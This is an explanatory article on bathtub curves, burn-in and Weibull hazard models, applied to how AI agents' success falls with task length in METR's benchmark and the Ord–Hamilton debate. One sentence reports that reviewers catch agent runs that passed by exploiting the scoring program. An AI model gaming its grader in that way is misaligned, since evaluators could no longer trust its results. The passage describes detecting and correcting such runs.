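# Bathtub curves, burn-in and constant-hazard models of AI agent failure over task length

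## What are hazard rates, bathtub curves and burn-in?

In reliability engineering, the study of how and when products fail, the bathtub curve plots the risk of failure against age. It is named for its shape. The risk is high at the start, when units with manufacturing faults fail, low and level through the middle, and high again at the end as parts wear out. Manufacturers address the early failures with burn-in, which means running new units for a while before shipping them so that the faulty ones fail in the factory.

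The same mathematics applies to anything that can run for a time and then fail, including AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a long series of steps, such as writing and testing a program. For an agent, the length of the task replaces the age of the product, and the question is whether failures happen mostly near the start, at a steady rate, or more and more often as the agent goes on. The answer affects how much a short trial can reveal about a long job, and when somebody should check or restart an agent that has been running for days. This section covers hardware first because the terms come from there and engineers have decades of failure records to compare with the theory.

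### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

The survival curve S(t) is the probability of no failure up to time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time of failing in the next small interval, given no failure so far. The formula is h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which the survival curve falls divided by its current value. The condition "given no failure so far" matters because the hazard can be high even when few failures occur. Few people die at 105, for example, because few reach that age, but the hazard at 105 is very high.

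Summing the hazard from the start up to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t). Since −S′(t)/S(t) is the rate of change of −ln S(t), the sum comes to −ln S(t), and turning that round gives the formula on which everything else rests:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Suppose 1,000 pumps of make A have a hazard of 0.1 per year at every age, and 1,000 of make B have a hazard of 0.2 per year in the first year and 0.05 per year after that. Over three years both makes accumulate a hazard of 0.3, so the same share of each survives, exp(−0.3), or 741 pumps. But after one year 905 of make A are still running and only 819 of make B, so survival at a single age doesn't show how the hazard changes over time. Breakdown counts can also mislead. Make A's hazard is constant, but it loses 95 pumps in its first year, 86 in its second and 78 in its third because fewer are left to break.

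### The Weibull distribution and the memoryless case

For a hazard that moves in one direction, engineers mostly use a formula that Waloddi Weibull described in 1939:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s fixes the unit of time; whatever the value of k, 37% of units survive to age s. The shape k sets the direction of the hazard. Comparing the formula with S(t) = exp(−H(t)) shows that H(t) = (t/s)^k, and differentiating gives the hazard:

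h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

When k is below 1, the exponent k − 1 is negative, so the hazard falls with age, and when k is above 1, the hazard rises. At k = 1 the hazard is 1/s at every age. For s = 100 hours, the hazards per hour are as follows, with the share of units still running in brackets.

| Age | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 1.0% (61%) | 1.0% (78%) | 0.5% (94%) |
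| 100 hours | 0.5% (37%) | 1.0% (37%) | 2.0% (37%) |
| 400 hours | 0.25% (14%) | 1.0% (1.8%) | 8.0% (about 1 in 9 million) |

A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that a unit's age does not affect its chance of surviving a further u hours. For a unit of age t, that chance is S(t+u)/S(t). When k = 1, this is exp(−(t+u)/s) / exp(−t/s) = exp(−u/s), which is also the chance that a new unit lasts u hours.

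Units with a constant hazard therefore have a half-life, as radioactive atoms do. Half of any group fails by the time each member has accumulated a further ln 2, or 0.69, of hazard. At a constant hazard, this takes the same time from any starting age. When s is 100 hours, it takes 69 hours for both a new unit and one that has already run for 400 hours. With k = 0.5, the wait gets longer with age because hazard accumulates ever more slowly. Half of the new units fail within 48 hours, but half of those that reach 100 hours last at least another 187. With k = 2, the wait shrinks from 83 hours for a new unit to 30 for one that has run for 100. Within the Weibull family, only k = 1 gives a half-life that doesn't depend on the unit's age.

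### Building the bathtub

A Weibull hazard can't fall and then rise, so a bathtub curve needs more than one term. If a unit can fail through any of several independent mechanisms, it has to survive all of them, so the survival probabilities multiply and the hazards add. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which models the upkeep of computers in space, writes the bathtub curve as the sum of a constant, an early term that decays exponentially and a wear-out term that grows like a Weibull hazard with k above 1.

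In an invented example, the constant term is 0.02 per year, the early term starts at 0.10 and decays on a scale of six months, and the wear-out term is 0.08 × (t/10)^3, with t in years. The total hazard is 0.12 per year at the start, a little over 0.02 at two years and 0.10 at ten.

Each part of the curve has physical causes. For early defects, *Deciphering infant mortality. Part 1* (2016) gives the example of an incandescent bulb with a thin spot in its filament. The thin spot has a higher resistance than the rest of the wire, so the same current heats it more and it fails first. Chance failures come from events that strike old and new units alike, such as a voltage spike that ruins an electric motor's insulation. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) lists voltage spikes among the causes of motor failure. It also names metal fatigue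 and mechanical wear as the typical reasons simple parts fail with age.

A bathtub curve can describe the life of one machine, or it can describe a population in which no single machine follows the curve. This distinction will matter a good deal for agents. *Bayesian non-parametric specification of bathtub shaped hazard rate functions* (Arnold, Chukova and Hayakawa, 2023) gives a single-machine example, a repeatedly repaired loading vehicle from a Swedish mine that broke down most often early and late in its working life. The paper also describes a population in which some items have manufacturing defects and fail early, while the rest run until they wear out. In that case, the early fall in the hazard rate comes from the mixture of weak and strong units.

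### What burn-in does

Burn-in depends on that mixture. Suppose 50 devices in a batch of 1,000 have a bad joint that gives them a hazard of 5% per hour, while the other 950 have a hazard of 0.01% per hour. If the maker runs the whole batch for 60 hours, 47 or 48 of the bad devices will fail, along with about six good ones. The share of bad devices falls from one in 20 in the original batch to roughly one in 380 among the survivors. Electronics makers often raise the temperature and voltage to bring the defects out faster.

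The burn-in test improved the batch by removing weak devices, not by making any device better, so it only helps when some devices are weaker than others. If all 1,000 had the same constant hazard, the 60 hours would destroy a few and leave the rest exactly as reliable as when they were new. If they all wore out with k = 2, burn-in would do harm, because it would use up part of each device's low-hazard early life before the customer got it. (Some machines do improve as their parts bed in, but that gain is separate from weeding out weak ones.) Even where burn-in works, it takes time and produces scrap, so a maker who finds out why the joints are bad will do better to fix the soldering.

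The flat middle of the bathtub curve may depend on this kind of sorting. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a constant hazard is a fair approximation for sudden semiconductor faults only once infant mortality is over.

### How often real equipment follows the curve

Not often. The best-known evidence comes from F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, two engineers at United Airlines, whose *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* appeared in 1978. The airline was lengthening the intervals between overhauls and wanted to know whether older equipment really failed more. For each type of component, as Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* recounts, its analysts plotted the chance of failing in the next interval against age since manufacture, overhaul or repair. The plots fell into six shapes. NASA sets the United percentages beside those of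 a Swedish study and a US Navy study:

| How the chance of failure changes with age | United Airlines, 1968 data | Swedish study, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then low, then high (bathtub) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Steady or slowly rising, then marked wear-out | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Gradual rise, no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a steady level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
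| Constant | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High when new, then steady or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

(The printed chart has the gradual-rise row and the bottom row in a different column order from the others. The order here is the one in which every column adds up to 100, and it agrees with the United figures that Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* lists.)

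So the full bathtub curve described 3 or 4% of items. Adding the bathtub row to the bottom row, 72% of the United items and 69% of the Swedish ones had high early failure, but only 6% and 4% showed marked wear-out. The airline data mostly undermined the belief that complicated equipment has an age at which it starts to wear out. NASA attributes this to complexity. A tire or a brake pad has one main way of wearing out, while a complex unit has hundreds of interacting parts that fail for different reasons at different ages.

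In the Navy column, wear-out was more common, at 20%, and early failure was rarer. Tim Allen, a reliability analyst at the Navy's submarine maintenance office, passes on an explanation for each in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. The extra wear-out was partly due to saltwater corrosion, and there were fewer early failures because the Navy tests its ships and runs them in before they enter service. If that is right, the bathtub's left wall is missing because the early failures happened during burn-in, before the data began.

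The percentages count types of item. STLE's *Failure probability curves*, from an engineering society's magazine, makes this clear, but Accendo Reliability repeats them as shares of failures. If crews always replace a component at five years, its records can't show how it would have performed at ten. Allen makes a similar point about the submarine records, which support no forecast beyond the ages they cover.

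Still, mistaking the shape of the hazard curve costs money. The maintenance plan for Trident submarines called for new hydraulic cylinders in the torpedo tubes every 160 months. Allen reports for Reliabilityweb that when an engineer plotted failures of the cylinders that work the slide valves, the line was flat, if anything sloping very slightly down. The other cylinders gave similar results. The Navy dropped the replacements and put the avoided cost at $2.3 million. Replacing a part doesn't reduce the risk of failure if the new part has the same constant hazard as the old one. Overhaul can even increase that risk, since according to NASA it often introduces a burst of infant mortality into a stable system.

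Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, argue that a practical hazard function is unlikely to decrease near time zero as the bathtub curve does, and they urge great care in using the curve to justify burn-in. The textbook curve can be strange at its start, because the Weibull formula gives an infinite hazard at the instant of switching on for any k below 1. Real defects usually take some time to cause damage. Even the bulb with the thin filament has to heat up, so its hazard seems more likely to start low, rise to a peak and only then decline. A burn-in that stopped before the peak would pass most of the bad bulbs.

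Hard drives provide the largest modern test. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analyzed 504,624 drives and 31,881 failures from the daily records of Backblaze, a cloud-storage company. They found a bathtub curve across the fleet, which they modeled by combining an early component with k = 0.28 and a wear-out component with k = 1.57. The early component outweighs the wear-out component for only the first four and a half months. The wear-out hazard then rises slowly, increasing by about half when a drive's age doubles, whereas it would quadruple with the k of 3 in a formula common in storage simulations. That formula predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred, and it fitted the records worse than a constant hazard did.

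Backblaze's own *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* sounds more critical of the bathtub description, likening the shape to "an ankle-high wall at the entrance to a walk-in shower". The two accounts are closer than they seem, since a brief early hump followed by a long shallow slope doesn't look much like a bathtub either. Amer and Long found that the mix of drives in the fleet mattered far more than the shape of the curve. Giving each drive model its own level of risk improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit to the data, by about 8,800 units. Letting the hazard vary with age improved it by a further 1,400.

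### The shapes an agent's hazard could take

For an agent, progress through a task takes the place of age. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, failures tend to come early, and an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

If the hazard rate is constant, each hour of work carries the same risk of failure, no matter how much work came before it. The success rate then falls by the same factor with each hour added to the task. For example, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks.

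If the hazard rises, the agent in a sense wears out. Each further hour is riskier than the last, so anyone who judges the agent by a good record on short tasks will overestimate how well it does on long ones. A bathtub curve combines the two shapes, with the hazard falling at first and rising later. Observing the rise would require many agents that had lasted long enough to reach it.

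## How is an agent's failure measured against task length?

Most of the evidence on how agents perform as tasks get longer comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where the researchers noted that agents often have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR measures the length of every task in human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon, or T50, is the human time of the tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing.

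### From timed experts to a fitted curve

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

METR first times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and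 validity of AI time horizons*, say that people usually make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value.

METR then connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its loop of actions, and has it attempt each task in six independent runs. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR, gives eight runs per task as typical. A run can take many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The scoring program marks each result as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also check for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring, and rescore them where necessary.

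Finally METR fits a log-logistic curve to each agent's passes and fails:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and S(t) is the estimated chance of success, which is one half at t = T50. The slope β sets how quickly S(t) falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure, meaning failures per success, are (t/T50)^β, so with β = 1, doubling a task's length doubles these odds. The fitted values of T50 and β are those that make the observed results most likely, with less weight given to tasks from large families. A task in a family of nine counts a third as much as one that is the only task in its family.

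Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

T_p = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in the first bracket is 1/4. METR published both horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists them as 2 hours 17 minutes for T50 and 25 minutes for T80. These imply a slope of about 0.81, since 137 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.81) is about 25 minutes. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

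It also gives a T99 of about half a minute, but this is an unreliable estimate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on whether a few of those tasks were broken.

Failures on easy tasks distort the rest of the curve too. Barry showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, by changing its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, T50 fell from 12 hours to nine, while T80 nearly doubled to over two hours. The curve has only two parameters, so it can accommodate a few odd failures on trivial tasks only by becoming flatter everywhere, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. There are few very long tasks to keep the curve from overestimating success at those lengths.

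### What a run records

METR's log-logistic curve looks like a survival curve, but it is based on much less detailed data than reliability engineers use. Their basic observation is the time of failure, and Backblaze's daily records, for example, show when each hard drive failed. METR's curve uses only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong. An agent that misreads the instructions in its first minute and then works for hours on the wrong problem gets the same fail as one that does everything right until the last file.

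Task length is also measured in human working time, not the agent's running time. METR warns against the common misreading that a two-hour horizon means an agent can work alone for two hours. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't report their exact working times because these vary so much with the company hosting the model and with the set-up. A hazard read off the curve is therefore a risk per hour of human labor, and converting it to a risk per step, per token or per hour of running time requires further data. To use METR's curve for an agent that has been running for three days, an operator would first have to work out how long a person would have needed for the same work.

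Task length is unlike a drive's age because the four-hour tasks in METR's suite are different tasks from the one-hour ones, while a four-year-old drive is the same drive it was at one year. METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as a long task. By its definition, 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only make sense to somebody who remembers what has already failed. So when success drops between one hour and four, the agent may have more time to go wrong, or the four-hour tasks may be harder from the first minute.

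A survival curve can't rise, because a unit that has failed stays failed. An agent's success rate doesn't have to fall as tasks get longer, so Nguyen and Fithian have to assume that it does in order to define a horizon.

An agent with a T50 of two hours can still pass some two-hour tasks consistently and fail others consistently. METR reports that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

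### How accurate the human clock is

Two people with similar experience can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry found that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. A task listed at one hour based on one person's timing could easily have a true length of 20 minutes or three hours. On Barry's figures, the mean of four timings should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. Guesses are less accurate than single timings. Where METR had both an expert's guess and later timings, 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four.

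Errors in the listed task lengths make the fitted drop in success shallower than the true one. If some tasks listed at four hours really take one hour, agents will pass too many of them, and if some listed at ten minutes really take an hour, agents will fail too many of those. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons moved, and projecting the trend back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this cut T50 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised T80 from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. The corresponding slope rises from 0.60 to 0.77, a large change if the slope is used to infer whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. The correction is rough, because in Barry's simulations the same amount of added error sometimes left T50 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

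METR also averages only the successful human attempts, so a person who gave up on a task after six hours has no effect on its listed length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double across generations of models, changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every agent's horizon by that factor, which doesn't change the doubling time.

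Even an accurate measure of how long a task takes humans may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. They gave each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty and each of 26 AI models its own ability, and let the relation between human time and difficulty curve to fit the data.

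The line relating difficulty to human time is close to straight except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has thus made a much smaller advance than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The new curves predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

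The hazard is close to zero along the flat stretch, so agents are almost no more likely to fail at tasks that take humans 30 minutes than at tasks that take two. This is probably because the two-minute and 30-minute tasks in this suite happen to be about equally hard for AI. The curve does not follow one agent at work, so it does not show that agents go through a safe period after the second minute. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than today's could bring further flat or steep stretches.

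### Current horizons

T50 estimates for individual models have become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a T50 of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by refitting the curve to many random resamples of its task families, tasks and runs. Because there are so few very long tasks, the estimate varies widely depending on which of them a resample includes. The human times for long tasks are also more often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

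METR responded in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Cotra had put the pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little under two doublings a year, so the four-month figure presumably describes recent models.

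The update reported weaker results on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Shorter horizons at work

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how well coding agents performed inside the company and where their performance remained uneven. The first two rows below show the estimated shares of research tasks that agents finished without human help, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated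 Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows come from drawing METR's curve through the middle of each band, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied T50 | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied T80 | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and both T80 figures lie well below the range of the data, but the T50 figures are still informative. They double about every five months, much as METR's horizons do. The October figure, though, was less than a fifth of the horizon METR had measured in February for Opus 4.6, an older model.

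The gap is wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks into METR horizons and compared these with company data. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model available on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour estimate is the weakest number in the comparison because it extrapolates well past the point where METR considers its own measurements reliable.

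Part of the gap comes from what the two sides count. METR stresses that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and don't involve other people. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR's contractors start each task with no more knowledge of the project than a new hire, so a task that takes them two hours might take somebody who knows the project much less. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at two hours would be rated longer by METR.

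Naam's article replies to the objection that some research tasks are impossible because the idea behind them doesn't work. Such tasks would affect T80 most and T50 much less. If they made up more than a fifth of the tasks at every length, no agent could reach 80%.

The workplace figures may still be a sound guide to work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were tested on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Length also accounts for only part of a task's difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. That 54-point difference is about five times the drop from the two-to-four-hour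 band to the four-to-eight-hour band.

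## Is the failure rate constant over a task, or does it fall?

The simplest possibility is that the hazard stays constant, so each agent has a half-life. Ord argued for this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), using METR's original results. He dropped the idea in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton's new analysis of METR's data pointed to a hazard that falls as tasks get longer.

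Both positions concern the pooled hazard, which is calculated from a success curve that combines many different tasks. Ord noted from the start that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the pooled hazard fall even if the hazard within each task is constant. A falling hazard here therefore means that the hazard falls as task length increases on METR's curve, and neither Ord nor Hamilton observed an agent becoming more reliable as it worked.

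### A task as a chain of subtasks

METR's results led Ord to ask why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row.

Ord models a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task. Suppose each subtask takes a person ten minutes, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, whatever happened before. A one-hour task has six subtasks, so the agent completes it with probability 0.95^6, or 74%. An eight-hour task has 48 subtasks, so the probability is 8.5%. Doubling the length to 16 hours squares that probability, giving 0.7%.

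The subtasks don't have to be equally long. It is enough that the chance of success depends only on the total human time, however one divides up the work. A 60-minute task then carries the same risk as six ten-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. In symbols, for any two lengths a and b:

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

The hazard λ, measured per minute of human time, is constant only if the survival curve is exponential, S(t) = exp(−λt). This is the Weibull curve with k = 1, and its half-life, ln 2/λ, is METR's T50.

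Every other horizon follows from T50. The agent succeeds with probability p at the length where exp(−λt) = p, which is t = −ln p/λ. Dividing this by the half-life gives:

T_p/T50 = ln p/ln 0.5

For 80% success, the ratio is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, so T80 is about a third of T50. (As a check, three stretches at 80% each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.) For 99%, the ratio is 0.01005/0.693, or 0.0145, so T99 is about a seventieth of T50. An agent with a T50 of one hour would reach 99% only on tasks of 52 seconds or less. T99.9 is about a seven-hundredth of T50, and each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten.

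Ord converted these ratios into waiting times. METR's horizons were then doubling every seven months, and multiplying a horizon by 70 takes about six doublings. T99 should therefore reach any given length about four years after T50 does. If horizons double every four months, as in METR's more recent chart, the wait would be about two years.

Ord also concluded that if one failed subtask makes the whole task fail, current agents can't be very good at recovering from mistakes. A constant hazard would also make them memoryless, which Ord thought would be surprising in a system that reasons.

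### How well the half-life fitted

Ord's evidence was mostly a comparison by eye. METR had plotted success against task length for six agents and drawn a log-logistic curve through each plot, and Ord added an exponential curve to each. The exponential fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse. Ord judged the two about equal overall but preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable parameter instead of two.

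The ratio of T80 to T50 gives a rough check on the constant-hazard model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a T50 of 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies a T80 of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord did not run a formal test but called for one.

METR had also found that T50 and T80 were growing at almost the same pace, doubling every 212 and 213 days. Ord builds on this finding in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the web version of the essay. He argues that horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor throughout the task, whatever the shape of the curve.

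Halving the hazard doubles the horizons when the hazard is constant, but not in general. Halving a Weibull hazard with k = 0.6 at every length multiplies all the horizons by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. Cutting that hazard by only about a third would double them. Equal growth at every success rate means that the curve keeps its shape as it stretches, but many curves besides the exponential can do that.

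In METR's data, human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. Human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then give them 25% at three hours, about 6% at six and about 0.4% at 12, but they were still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The plot also combined testers of different ability, which would make the overall success rate fall more slowly than an exponential even if each person had a constant hazard.

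Ord claimed only that agents had a roughly constant hazard, and so a half-life, on one suite of tasks, and that the data didn't yet justify a more complicated model. It was unknown whether the pattern held elsewhere. Even if it didn't, Ord expected a constant hazard to be a useful baseline, because systematic departures from it might hint at what agents were doing wrong or right.

### Letting the hazard change

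In January 2026 Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which k can take any positive value. The estimates of k were below 1 for people and for every AI model, so the fitted failure rate falls over a task. An estimate near 1 would have supported the half-life model, in which the rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's estimates as about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models.

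These values imply quite different rates of decline. At k = 0.9, the pooled hazard at four hours is 87% of what it is at one hour, which is hard to distinguish from constant. At k = 0.6 it is 57%, and at the human value of 0.37 it is 42%. The human estimate also agrees with the figures Ord had noticed. If people complete half of their 90-minute tasks and k is 0.37, they should complete 22% of their 12-hour tasks.

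Newer AI models had much lower hazards than older ones, almost entirely because their scale s was larger. Hamilton found no clear relation between a model's accuracy and its k. If k stays the same while s grows, T99 and T50 grow in proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. After METR released more data, Hamilton repeated the fits and found that the scales of GPT-5 and Claude Opus had become similar to the human scale, though the human k was still lower.

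A lower k isn't always an advantage. If an agent with k = 0.6 and a person with k = 0.37 both have a T50 of ten hours, the person succeeds more often on 40-hour tasks (31% to the agent's 20%), but the agent succeeds more often on one-hour tasks (84% to the person's 74%).

Hamilton interpreted the fits to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent has a higher background risk of failure throughout. The fits can't establish this, and Hamilton acknowledged that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data. METR (2026) also notes that its human testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Such failures would lower the success rate on short tasks and flatten the human curve.

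Hamilton also warned against reading too much into individual estimates. The fits estimate two related quantities from limited data, and the early AI models failed so often on all but the shortest tasks that their results are hard to interpret.

### Why Ord changed position

Ord accepted Hamilton's result within two weeks, because every AI model had a k significantly below 1. If the true value were 1, the estimates should have fallen on both sides of it. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, since the Weibull curve can always fit at least as well as the exponential, which is a special case of it.

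This argument is good but weaker than it looks, because Hamilton's estimates for the 14 AI models aren't independent. If they were independent and the true value were 1, all 14 would fall below 1 by chance only about once in 16,000 times. But the models attempted largely the same tasks, so anything about the task suite that flattens one model's curve will tend to flatten the others.

Errors in the listed task lengths make the failure rate appear to fall more steeply over a task than it does, and Barry's METR note allows a rough estimate of how much. For a Weibull curve, T80/T50 = 0.322^(1/k), so k can be calculated from the two horizons, and k = 1 means a constant hazard. Barry's Weibull fit for Claude Opus 4.6 had a T50 of about 11 hours and a T80 of about 1 hour 8 minutes, which implies a k of 0.5. After Barry's correction for errors in the lengths, the horizons were 6 hours 49 minutes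 and 1 hour 14 minutes, which raises k to 0.66. On these figures, the errors account for about a third of the gap between the first estimate and a constant hazard. The correction is very uncertain, but k would reach 1 only if the correction greatly understated the effect of the errors.

Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. Its T50 was excellent for its time but its T80 was only average, a combination that a low k would produce. Before METR added the model's data, Ord had been quite sure that its k would be closer to the human value. But in Hamilton's fit, its k was similar to other agents' and its scale was similar to humans'. Ord could only suggest that the data for any single model are noisy.

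Later work suggests that the curve for Opus 4.5 did not have an unusual shape. Until March 3, 2026, METR's software contained a mistake that penalized steep slopes. According to Barry, this made every curve a little too shallow, which raised T50 for strong models and generally lowered T80. The published T50 and T80 for Opus 4.5 were therefore probably too far apart. When Zhao fitted log-logistic curves to version 1.1 of the suite, the slope for Opus 4.5 was 0.80, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.79.

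### Weibull or log-logistic?

The evidence against a constant hazard doesn't show that the Weibull curve is right. Hamilton also fitted METR's log-logistic curve to the 14 AI models and compared it with the Weibull using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Each curve scored better on seven models. Both have two parameters, so the scores differ only in how closely the curves fit. When Hamilton fitted the models jointly, the log-logistic did slightly better.

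In a harder test, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted about a dozen kinds of curve to the remaining data, and scored their predictions for the missing family. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best on both of Barry's measures. The Weibull, the log-logistic with separate slopes, and a flexible curve with no fixed formula came next, and all did about equally well. Nguyen and Fithian compared shared and separate slopes again, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

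The shared slope probably contributed more to the winning curve's success than the log-logistic formula did. With only 228 tasks, estimates of each model's own slope are so noisy that a shared slope gives better predictions. Barry didn't try a Weibull curve with one k for all models, which would have made the comparison between the two formulas fairer. Barry didn't test the exponential either, so the results aren't direct evidence for or against a constant hazard. They do support Hamilton's finding that AI models differ mainly in scale, and they are a reason not to read much into the difference between a k of 0.6 for one model and 0.8 for another.

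The choice of formula also affects what happens to the hazard on short tasks. The hazard of a log-logistic curve is:

h(t) = (β/t) × (t/T50)^β/(1 + (t/T50)^β)

If β is 1 or less, the hazard falls at every task length. METR's curves therefore implied a falling pooled hazard for many models before anyone fitted a Weibull model. If β is above 1, the hazard rises to a peak and then falls.

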